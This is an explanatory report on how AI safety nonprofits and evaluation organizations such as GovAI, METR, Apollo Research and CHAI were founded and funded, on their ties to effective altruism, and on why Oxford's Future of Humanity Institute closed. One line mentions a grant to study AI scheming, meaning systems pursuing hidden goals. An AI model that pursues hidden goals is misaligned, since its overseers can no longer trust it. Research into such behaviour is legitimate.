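# Who founded and first funded AI safety nonprofits and evaluation organizations

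## The networks and donors that AI safety organizations came from

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, especially from systems that could one day outperform people at most tasks. The companies that develop the most capable models (often called frontier labs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety researchers. Smaller organizations outside the labs, most of them nonprofits, do technical research, study how governments and companies should govern AI, or test the labs' models for dangerous abilities. Eight of the best known are Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Epoch AI, Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

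The oldest of the eight organizations dates from the late 2010s, and the field they entered was tiny. In August 2015, two of its main institutions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each ran on about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). People starting new organizations had few places to find colleagues and even fewer to find money.

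### Four networks

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its institutions include the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences, an online forum and a set of grantmaking funds; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. The movement first focused on global poverty and farm animals. It took up AI on the argument that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention if it would be large enough and few others are working on it. Alexander Berger, who heads the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gave roughly that reason for his organization's early interest in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger also said that the EA label now carries "a lot of baggage",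 that many of his staff come from outside the movement, and that Coefficient still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. People disagree about how much contact of this kind makes an organization part of EA.

The rationalist community formed around the LessWrong forum and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it wrote about risks from advanced AI well before most academics did. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years, Yudkowsky had decided that giving such a system humane values was a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that the institute's stated mission remained building a "Friendly"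 AI until 2006.

Starting in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, at first on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started. LessWrong grew out of those posts. The LessWrong community includes the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong today.

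According to Open Philanthropy, which later became its largest known donor, MIRI mostly wrote for the public, courted intellectuals and co-hosted an annual conference until about 2013. That year it took its present name and turned to highly theoretical mathematics. It also ran workshops for researchers from other backgrounds and paid for groups elsewhere to run their own, so for some years it was also a meeting place. By 2020 its leaders had lost confidence that the research would succeed in time. Since 2023 MIRI has put most of its effort into public communication and policy, and it now argues that AI development should stop until someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

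The academic network consists of university centres. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2013, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. CHAI built on the interests of Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Universities offered doctoral students, a payroll, and a name that officials recognized, which a new charity could not, but they did not necessarily offer a separate source of money. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported at the time that Open Philanthropy made a grant towards CHAI's launch. In 2019, Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. An organization that came out of a university centre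 may therefore have been funded indirectly by the same donor as one that came out of effective altruism.

Industry contributed mainly people. Several staff left OpenAI, founded in 2015, in late 2020 and early 2021. They included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with others from the company, and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. Company money for outside safety work came later and in smaller sums. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in late 2023, when all eight organizations already existed. The fund had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Money had also gone from philanthropy to industry in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

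These networks overlap, and one person can belong to all four, such as a doctoral student who writes on LessWrong, lives for a year on a grant from an effective altruist fund and then takes a job at a frontier lab. Andrew Critch's career, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes it, spans several of them. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital, and held a research fellowship at MIRI and then a research post at CHAI. He also co-founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers, and set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he has worked on both the applicant and donor sides of funding.

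The people who judge applications are just as mixed, and the 2024 and 2025 panels together drew on all four networks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) name assessors including Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours; Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic; and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face.

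### The early donors

Open Philanthropy was the largest of the early donors and is still the largest. It announced on 18 November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes, by Smith's count, came from Tuna and Moskovitz, though it now also advises other donors.

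The funder named risks from AI as a priority cause in March 2015. That August it gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had opened the year before and was running a research competition with Elon Musk's money. Musk had promised $10 million, of which the first round was to hand out about $6 million. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives two reasons for adding to that sum: the further projects it would pay for, and the less tangible value of backing the field's first formal call for proposals. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the real increase in the funder's giving to 2016, when AI became one of its focus areas.

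Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. A donor that large appears in the accounts of many organizations, whether or not it helped start them. An organization's largest funder today may not be the one whose money let it begin work, so the two have to be looked up separately.

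The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn was already a leading donor to the field before 2012, along with the investor Peter Thiel, who seems to have stopped giving to it after 2015. From 2017, some of Tallinn's grants went through BERI. In 2019, BERI passed this work to SFF with a starting grant of about $2 million, also from Tallinn. His giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, largely because he had pledged in 2020 to tie the scale of his giving to the price of the cryptocurrency Ether, which had since risen.

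SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects applications and organizes their assessment, while the donors decide what to pay. Under its method, the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"), each assessor ranks the projects, and each donor chooses which assessors to rely on and how heavily. Donors who want the same project share its cost in proportion to what each is giving away. The method let other donors join. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) announced a round of $8 million to $12 million in which Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, took part. In the $63.64 million main round of 2026, SFF lists Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose fortunes supplied most of the field's early money, as joint sources of many grants, including those to Epoch AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. Tallinn is the only source for the grants to METR, CAIS and GovAI.

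The third early donor, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), was far smaller. The Centre for Effective Altruism started it in 2017 to pool gifts from many donors and make small grants for the long-run future. In practice, its focus narrowed to AI over the years. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million by the time it closed in 2026, an average of about $42,000 each. Many went to individual researchers. The managers who closed the fund recall in *Closing the LTFF* that few others were making grants in AI safety when they began.

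These sums are small next to Coefficient's. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are partly guesses, puts the LTFF's giving in 2025 at about $3 million and Coefficient's at $400 million. But founders often first need a few months' salary, and large institutions seldom make grants that small. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all. This is a fundraising argument, and the fund doesn't say how many organizations would not exist without such grants. Still, it suggests why a donor with little money could matter to the founding of these organizations.

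The donors also funded many of the same organizations, and sometimes one another. The LTFF reported in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) that it had asked SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million to fill its own budget. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI the next year, was on the LTFF's team at the time. MIRI, the central institution of the rationalist community, received money from all three donors. By July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy (about nine-tenths of the three donors' total), nearly $900,000 from SFF and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, the LTFF's parent programme, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A fourth large donor, the FTX Future Fund, arrived in 2022 and collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

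### From project to organization

Open Philanthropy began as part of a partnership and later became independent, and SFF took over a programme that BERI had run. Many of the organizations they support similarly grew out of existing ones.

An AI safety organization usually starts as a project inside a host, such as a university centre, a think tank or an existing charity. The host employs the staff, signs the contracts and is legally responsible for the work, and the project has no board of its own. This saves the founders months of paperwork but gives them less freedom. The LTFF, for example, stayed inside the Centre for Effective Altruism to the end. In *Closing the LTFF*, a manager of the fund describes liking unusual grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies. These grants created legal work and risk for the Centre, and over time the manager began to choose grants with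 the host's limits in mind.

Fiscal sponsorship is a looser arrangement in which a registered charity, the fiscal sponsor, receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own, usually in return for a percentage. Projects need sponsors because donors in the United States can deduct gifts only to recognized charities, known as 501(c)(3) organizations after the section of the tax code, and foundations find it much easier to give to them than to anyone else. SFF also needs an eligible recipient, because it keeps money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants.

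SFF's grant list has one column for the organization and another for the charity that receives the money. In 2026, Ashgro, Inc. received the grant for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme; BERI received the grant for the Oxford China Policy Lab; and Rethink Priorities, a research charity, received the grant for the Centre for AI Security and Access. Projects can change sponsors. The Agent Foundations Field Network received its money through Ashgro in 2025 and, for its technical research, through the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk in 2026.

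An incubator does more than a sponsor. It may look for founders, suggest what they should build, and give them salaries, advice and introductions to donors. One organization can be both, but a sponsor may have had no part in the idea, so a sponsor's name in a grant record does not prove that it incubated the project. Large donors have begun to do some of an incubator's work themselves. Through Project Tailwind, launched in 2026, Coefficient Giving looks for people who might found ambitious safety organizations, particularly staff at frontier AI companies.

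In a spin-out, a project leaves its host or sponsor and becomes a separate legal entity. The founders register a corporation, appoint its board, and transfer the staff, contracts and any unspent money to it. Because an organization may have worked under its own name for years before spinning out, two sources can give different founding years and both be correct.

Most projects that spin out become charities. Some of these have "Inc." in their names, such as FAR AI, Inc. and Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., because American charities are commonly corporations. Other projects become companies. One type, the public benefit corporation (PBC), is a for-profit company whose charter binds it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. A PBC can sell shares to investors, which a charity cannot, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible.

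Donors can still support a PBC if they tie the money to charitable work, and SFF's 2026 grant list seems to reflect this. Epoch AI and METR, both charities, received "general support" without further conditions. The grant to Apollo Research PBC was for its work on governance and scheming (AI systems pursuing hidden goals).

### When the eight began

In order of their first work under any host, the eight organizations began as follows:

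- GovAI took shape at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 and became independent in 2021.
- Redwood Research seems to have started in 2019, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and grew to its first real size in 2021.
- ARC opened in 2021, after Christiano left OpenAI.
- METR began in 2022 as an evaluations team inside ARC and separated from it in 2023.
- CAIS opened in 2022.
- Epoch AI also started in 2022, with Rethink Priorities as its sponsor.
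- FAR.AI followed in the same year.
- Apollo Research launched in 2023, likewise under Rethink Priorities.

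## How to decide whether a founder or organization is linked to effective altruism

Whether an AI safety organization came out of effective altruism depends on which ties count. The six relevant kinds of evidence are what the founders call themselves, where they worked before, who gave the first money, who incubated or sponsored the project, who sat on the first board, and where the organization announced itself and recruited. These often conflict. For example, a founder may rely on grants from the movement's donors but reject the label "effective altruist". Each kind of evidence therefore needs its own rule.

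### Six criteria

The rules depend on a list of organizations that belong to the movement. An organization goes on the list if it or an independent source describes it as part of effective altruism or the rationalist community. The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Rethink Priorities, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality qualify, as do the donors Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. University centres are harder to place. For example, listing the Future of Humanity Institute would count academic jobs there as ties to the movement, but omitting it may hide some real ties. It seems best to leave university centres off the list and then check whether adding them would change the result.

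A link to effective altruism counts only if it existed during the founding period, which runs to the end of the organization's first year of work. The ties of a director who joined five years later don't count, because they are evidence about what the organization became. A "no" needs evidence just as a "yes" does. If the record doesn't meet the rule for either, the answer is "unknown." Otherwise, the organizations that publish least would look the most independent of the movement.

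| Criterion | Yes | No | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-description | A founder or the organization claims either label | Every founder rejects both labels, and the organization claims neither | Dated first-person statements |
| Earlier work | A founder held a job or fellowship of at least three months at a listed body, or lived on a grant from one | Career records for all the founders show nothing of the kind | CVs, staff pages, grant lists |
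| First money | Listed donors gave at least half of the first year's money | Other sources gave more than half | Grant records, accounts |
| Incubator or sponsor | A listed body incubated the project or acted as its fiscal sponsor | The project had neither, or only unlisted ones | Launch posts, sponsors' reports |
| Board and family | A member of the first board, or a founder's close relative, worked for a listed body | The full first board had no such member, and no published report gives a family tie | Tax filings, biographies, press reports |
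| Announcement and recruitment | Staff posted the launch or the first job advertisements on the EA Forum or LessWrong | Both appeared only elsewhere | Archived posts and job pages |

Self-description is the most direct evidence, but many people avoid the label. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles who studies the AI safety community, recalled in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that people she met in 2019 wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. Relying on self-description would miss them. It could also wrongly include people who claim the label to get funding, as may have happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was giving out grants.

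Jobs are easier to verify, but a rule based on them can wrongly count people who took a post for the work or the salary and cared little for the movement. The three-month minimum excludes people who only attended a workshop. The rule also misses volunteers. Ahmed told Overthink that the community runs partly on voluntary labour, and years in a student group don't appear in an employment record.

Using first funding as evidence of a link probably yields the most false positives, because founders in this field have few funders to approach. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, US federal agencies have little appetite for alignment research, so most organizations turn to donors who worry about advanced AI, and those donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism. A founder with no interest in the movement would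 still apply to them. False negatives occur when an organization receives a listed donor's money indirectly, for example through a university.

Fiscal sponsorship alone can produce a false positive, so a coder should record it separately from incubation. Informal help can lead to a false negative, because an effective altruism organization that lends a founder a desk and makes introductions has done some of what an incubator does, but there may be no document to show it.

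Board and family ties are the easiest links to read too much into. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The article does not say whether the marriage or the job came before ARC opened in 2021, so it cannot settle by itself whether the family half of the criterion is met. Even if the dates were known, the marriage would not prove that the couple agree about anything. Links are most often missed because tax filings name directors without giving their earlier jobs. Evidence of family ties should come only from published reports, because searching people's private lives would be intrusive and still could not prove that no link exists.

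Announcing a project on LessWrong is weak evidence of a link to effective altruism, because many alignment researchers read one another's work there and the founder may simply want readers. A listing on the 80,000 Hours job board is even weaker evidence and does not count. The board's staff choose what to list, and by Ahmed's account they have included jobs at Microsoft and in the UK government. People in the closest networks may not advertise at all. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

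### Stuart Russell and the Berkeley centre

Stuart Russell is hard to classify because his funding suggests a link to effective altruism but his career does not. He studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate at Stanford and made foundational contributions to AI as a professor at Berkeley, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. CHAI, his centre at Berkeley, had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

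Russell does not appear to have said publicly whether he considers himself an effective altruist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell*, he works on AI safety because he thinks people will eventually build machines with superhuman intelligence and will then have to keep power over them forever. Many effective altruists would agree, but so would people who have never heard of the movement. His talk at a 2015 Effective Altruism Global conference, where Elon Musk also spoke, doesn't settle the question either.

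Stuart Russell's earlier work counts as a "no". *Stuart Russell*, a biography from Cambridge's Bennett School, lists university posts and scientific honours. The closest thing to a tie is his seat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He held it by February 2014, when GiveWell interviewed him for Coefficient Giving's *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering* (2014). The seat doesn't count as earlier work because the centre belongs to a university and an advisory seat is neither a job nor a fellowship.

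The centre's first funding clearly links it to effective altruism. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) reports that Russell already had about $2.1 million for his own research and his students, made up of roughly $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. (Some of the institute's money may have come from Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant.) But he had already committed most of the $2.1 million, or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money. It knew of no other donor likely to provide that money in the near future. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million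 to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer.

The funder's reasons complicate the "yes". It wanted a well-funded centre at a major university so that AI safety would become a normal part of machine learning, and it thought Russell was more focused on the risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. So part of his appeal was that he came from outside the movement's own institutions. The first funding is therefore poor evidence of what Russell believes, even though it is good evidence of who made the centre possible.

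Most of the $17.1 million came too late to count. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000. With the launch grant, these add up to about $17.7 million. The two totals probably differ because Good Ventures changed the 2021 figure in April 2024.

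The centre does not meet the incubator criterion, because the University of California hosted it and received the grant. However, Open Philanthropy had discussed a grant with Russell several times, and after making AI a priority for 2016 it began concrete talks with him about a new centre. A donor that helps to shape a plan does part of an incubator's job, but Open Philanthropy's account does not make clear whose idea the centre was.

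The other two criteria are unknown. A university centre does not need a charity board, and the nearest equivalent is the group of seven professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan listed in the grant record as Russell's co-investigators and collaborators. Their titles don't show whether any of them also worked for a listed body. According to CHAI's news page, Berkeley News reported the centre's launch on 29 August 2016 and the Guardian did so the next day. That points towards a "no", but the answer also depends on where the first job advertisements ran. CHAI therefore has one "yes", two "noes" and three unknowns.

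### Published maps of the network

Researchers and journalists have mapped the network on a larger scale, and their findings depend a good deal on where they started. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, then looked at 80,000 Hours and interviewed people in the field. Their paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly in moral decisions) and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It examines how the group forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and draws on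 it to describe close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation.

The study helps show where to look, and it supports treating forums and career services as evidence. It can't establish what share of AI safety organizations belong to the community, because a sample that starts from the grantees of an effective altruist fund will contain many organizations with effective altruist money. Ahmed also told Overthink that not all of her interviewees identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism.

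Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres trace ideas instead. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements whose followers hoped technology would transform human beings or carry them into space. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* examines why artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, became a dominant goal, and argues that much of the motivation has roots in Anglo-American eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to the AI safety movement.

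The paper uses intellectual history to link thinkers and organizations to ideologies. This can show the origin of an argument, but a founder may use an argument without knowing where it came from, or may have reached the same conclusion some other way. Globaia, which turned the paper's list of affiliations into a dataset, similarly cautions that people associated with these ideologies do not all hold every view in them, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of the connection.

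Roytburg and Miller map collaboration more quantitatively in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, and linked authors who had written together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The result held up in separate tests that randomly shuffled the labels and rewired the links between authors.

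The 83.1% figure shows that researchers on the two subjects mostly work apart, although just over half of those authors had at least some work that matched keywords from both fields. It does not measure ties to effective altruism, because a professor with no connection to the movement and a researcher at MIRI would be put in the same group if both wrote about alignment. The study also leaves out preprints that never reached a conference, and forum posts, where many people in the movement publish.

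Press coverage identifies links through people and money. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that it hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy (another effective altruist funder) and 80,000 Hours. The criteria for earlier work and boards cover these ties, but the article describes the organizations as they are now and mostly does not establish whether the ties existed when they were founded. The coverage is also not always independent of the scholarship. Ahmed said that her group's work partly inspired the Washington Post's reporting on AI safety groups at universities.

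### What a tie can prove

The main objection to all these maps is that they prove only association. Proving shared belief would require statements from the people concerned, and Ahmed's interviews suggest that those statements would vary. Evidence of control would be something like a grant condition, a director's vote, or a decision that an organization reversed because a donor objected. Kevin Frazier takes a related position in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). Transformer published a long criticism of the network while Coefficient Giving was its main funder, which counts against inferring control from funding, though one article doesn't prove that a publication is independent.

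The objection is right about belief but holds less well for influence, because a donor can shape a field just by choosing what to fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) "misguided", and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, those grantmakers changed what researchers do. A map of grants would show where to look for such an effect, but proving it would take evidence about what the researchers would otherwise have done.

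An organization's origin is a narrower question, and association with effective altruism is enough to answer it, provided the reader knows how much association "linked" requires.

### Three definitions

- **Narrow:** a founder or the organization claimed the effective altruist or rationalist label, and either a founder had worked for a listed body or a listed body incubated the organization.
- **Middle:** a founder had worked for a listed body, or a listed body incubated the organization, and at least one other criterion is also a "yes".
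- **Broad:** at least one of the six criteria is a "yes".

Every organization that meets the narrow definition also meets the middle and broad ones. The narrow definition will miss founders who avoid the effective altruism label, while the broad one will include almost anyone first funded by the field's large donors. The middle definition is the best single choice for describing a founding lineage because it requires a tie through people or institutions and a second tie of some kind. Fiscal sponsorship without incubation can count as that second tie, and it is enough on its own to meet the broad definition.

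Many answers will be unknown, so a count under any of the three definitions should give two figures. The lower figure includes only organizations that certainly qualify, and the higher one adds those that would qualify if the unknown answers were "yes". CHAI is linked only under the broad definition. It fails the other two whatever the missing answers are, because Russell had not worked for a listed body and no listed body incubated his centre.

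## The Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI and other governance organizations

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was one of the first institutions to research AI governance, which it took up in 2017. It had been founded twelve years earlier with quite different interests.

### How FHI began

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, founded FHI in 2005. He had been writing since 2001 about "existential risks", which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told him that the IT entrepreneur James Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Martin then gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history, a small part of which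 funded Bostrom and a few researchers for three years.

Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The report puts Martin's initial funding, with its extensions, at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford centre, incubated the institute and shared offices with it for years. Because FHI was part of the university, it had no charity board of its own.

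According to Sandberg, 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted research on systemic risk, and 20% from private donors. These shares seem to leave out research grants, such as the European Union money for FHI's first major project, on human enhancement. The large effective altruist donors therefore had no part in starting FHI.

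FHI helped start effective altruism. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the institute, was one of the movement's founders, and FHI listed effective altruism in its closing statement among the ideas it had helped develop. The institute had a similar tie to the rationalist community. Robin Hanson was an FHI research associate, and Sandberg counts Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, as part of the institute's outreach.

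AI became a main topic at FHI only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller, and FHI's income rose sharply afterwards. Its researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

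The move into governance followed from the work on AI safety. Sandberg recalls that staff came to see a technical solution as insufficient, because someone would still have to get developers to use it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled one reason why developers might not use it. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system and can go faster by taking less care, and a "winner-takes-all" prize gives them an incentive to do so.

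### GovAI's path from Yale to independence

Allan Dafoe, who built FHI's governance team, had been a professor at Yale. Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* says his earlier research covered peace between great powers, and reputation and honour as motives for war. In 2016 he started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale, and Ben Garfinkel was among its founding members. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. This history is why GovAI gave 2018 as its founding year when it announced that it was leaving Oxford, but now gives 2016 on its website.

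It is unclear who funded the Yale group. The Oxford programme opened in the year of Open Philanthropy's first major grant to FHI, so that grant may have supported it from the beginning, but this is only an inference from the dates. Open Philanthropy's earliest listed grant to GovAI itself was $450,000 in 2020, sent through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to bring two senior researchers and a postdoc to the centre.

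GovAI grew into FHI's largest team. Its early research included a 2018 report by Jeffrey Ding on China's AI capabilities and a proposal for a "windfall clause", under which companies would widely share extreme profits from AI. It left the university in 2021.

Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the bureaucratic restrictions of the Philosophy Faculty. In its announcement to "the EA community", GovAI attributed the departure to Dafoe's chance of a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford told him that he could not hold both posts, and GovAI could be an Oxford centre only if he held one there. The staff had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because they expected much less administration, and most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford anyway.

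The two accounts are compatible. The job offer explains why GovAI left when it did, and the bureaucracy helps explain why the staff did not look harder for a way to stay. GovAI's account is probably more reliable on the immediate cause, because GovAI wrote it at the time, while Sandberg wrote his three years later, as FHI closed after its own long dispute with the faculty.

Under the first plan for Dafoe's move, he would keep co-leading GovAI while working for DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could then study the regulation of AI companies. A staff member replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest in a decision would withdraw from that decision, and that GovAI wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia.

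By the relaunch, the plan had changed. GovAI named Garfinkel, who also headed FHI's AI governance team, as acting director, while Dafoe became president, advising the organization and collaborating on research. It is unknown whether the criticism prompted the change. Garfinkel later became the permanent director.

The relaunch post lists a five-person advisory board: Dafoe, Ord, Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and Toner and McCauley sat on OpenAI's board. The list shows that GovAI took early advice from people close to its main funder and to a frontier lab. It doesn't prove who controlled the new nonprofit, because an advisory board does not necessarily have the legal powers of a governing board.

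### GovAI's funders and present leadership

GovAI left Oxford before it had a charity of its own, and the Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its temporary fiscal sponsor. In its relaunch post, GovAI thanked three funders: Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a Swiss foundation) and Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's first grant after the departure was $2,537,600 over two years, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism, for research and for training people to enter the field.

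By July 2022, GovAI had received over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Some of that money may date from GovAI's years at Oxford. The entry gives no figure for the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million by the same date, about four-fifths of the combined amount from the three donors whose totals are known.

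It continued to give regularly, as its own list and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) record:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | General support, while at Oxford | $450,000 |
| By July 2022 | Building the field of AI governance | $2,537,600 |
| Undated | Workshop on computing power | $50,532 |
| Undated | Research assistant | $19,200 |
| 2023 | General support | $3,000,000 |
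| 2024 | General support | $2,500,000 |
| November 2024 | General support, in two grants | $1,000,000 |
| February 2025 | General support and field-building | $3,436,820 |
| June 2025 | General support | $2,800,000 |

These grants add up to about $15.8 million. The true total is higher because there was another grant in May 2025, mentioned in the June 2025 record without an amount. GovAI's first large independent funder has therefore remained one of its main funders, alongside Jaan Tallinn.

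GovAI is an American charity with a British subsidiary and has offices in Washington and London. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), introduced by Garfinkel as executive director, reports that the research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025 and that 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. Dafoe (2024) describes himself as GovAI's founder and trustee, and the Oxford Martin School also lists him as a board member. He is also Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, so the conflict of interest that the reader raised in 2021 now concerns GovAI's board rather than its management. GovAI's page on its history and legal form does not name the other directors.

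### Why FHI closed

FHI stayed at Oxford after GovAI left. It had reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but in 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In one case, staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million went unspent because FHI could not hire people. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, told Ough that a donor had offered to fund the project's expansion but that getting the grant through the university was too difficult.

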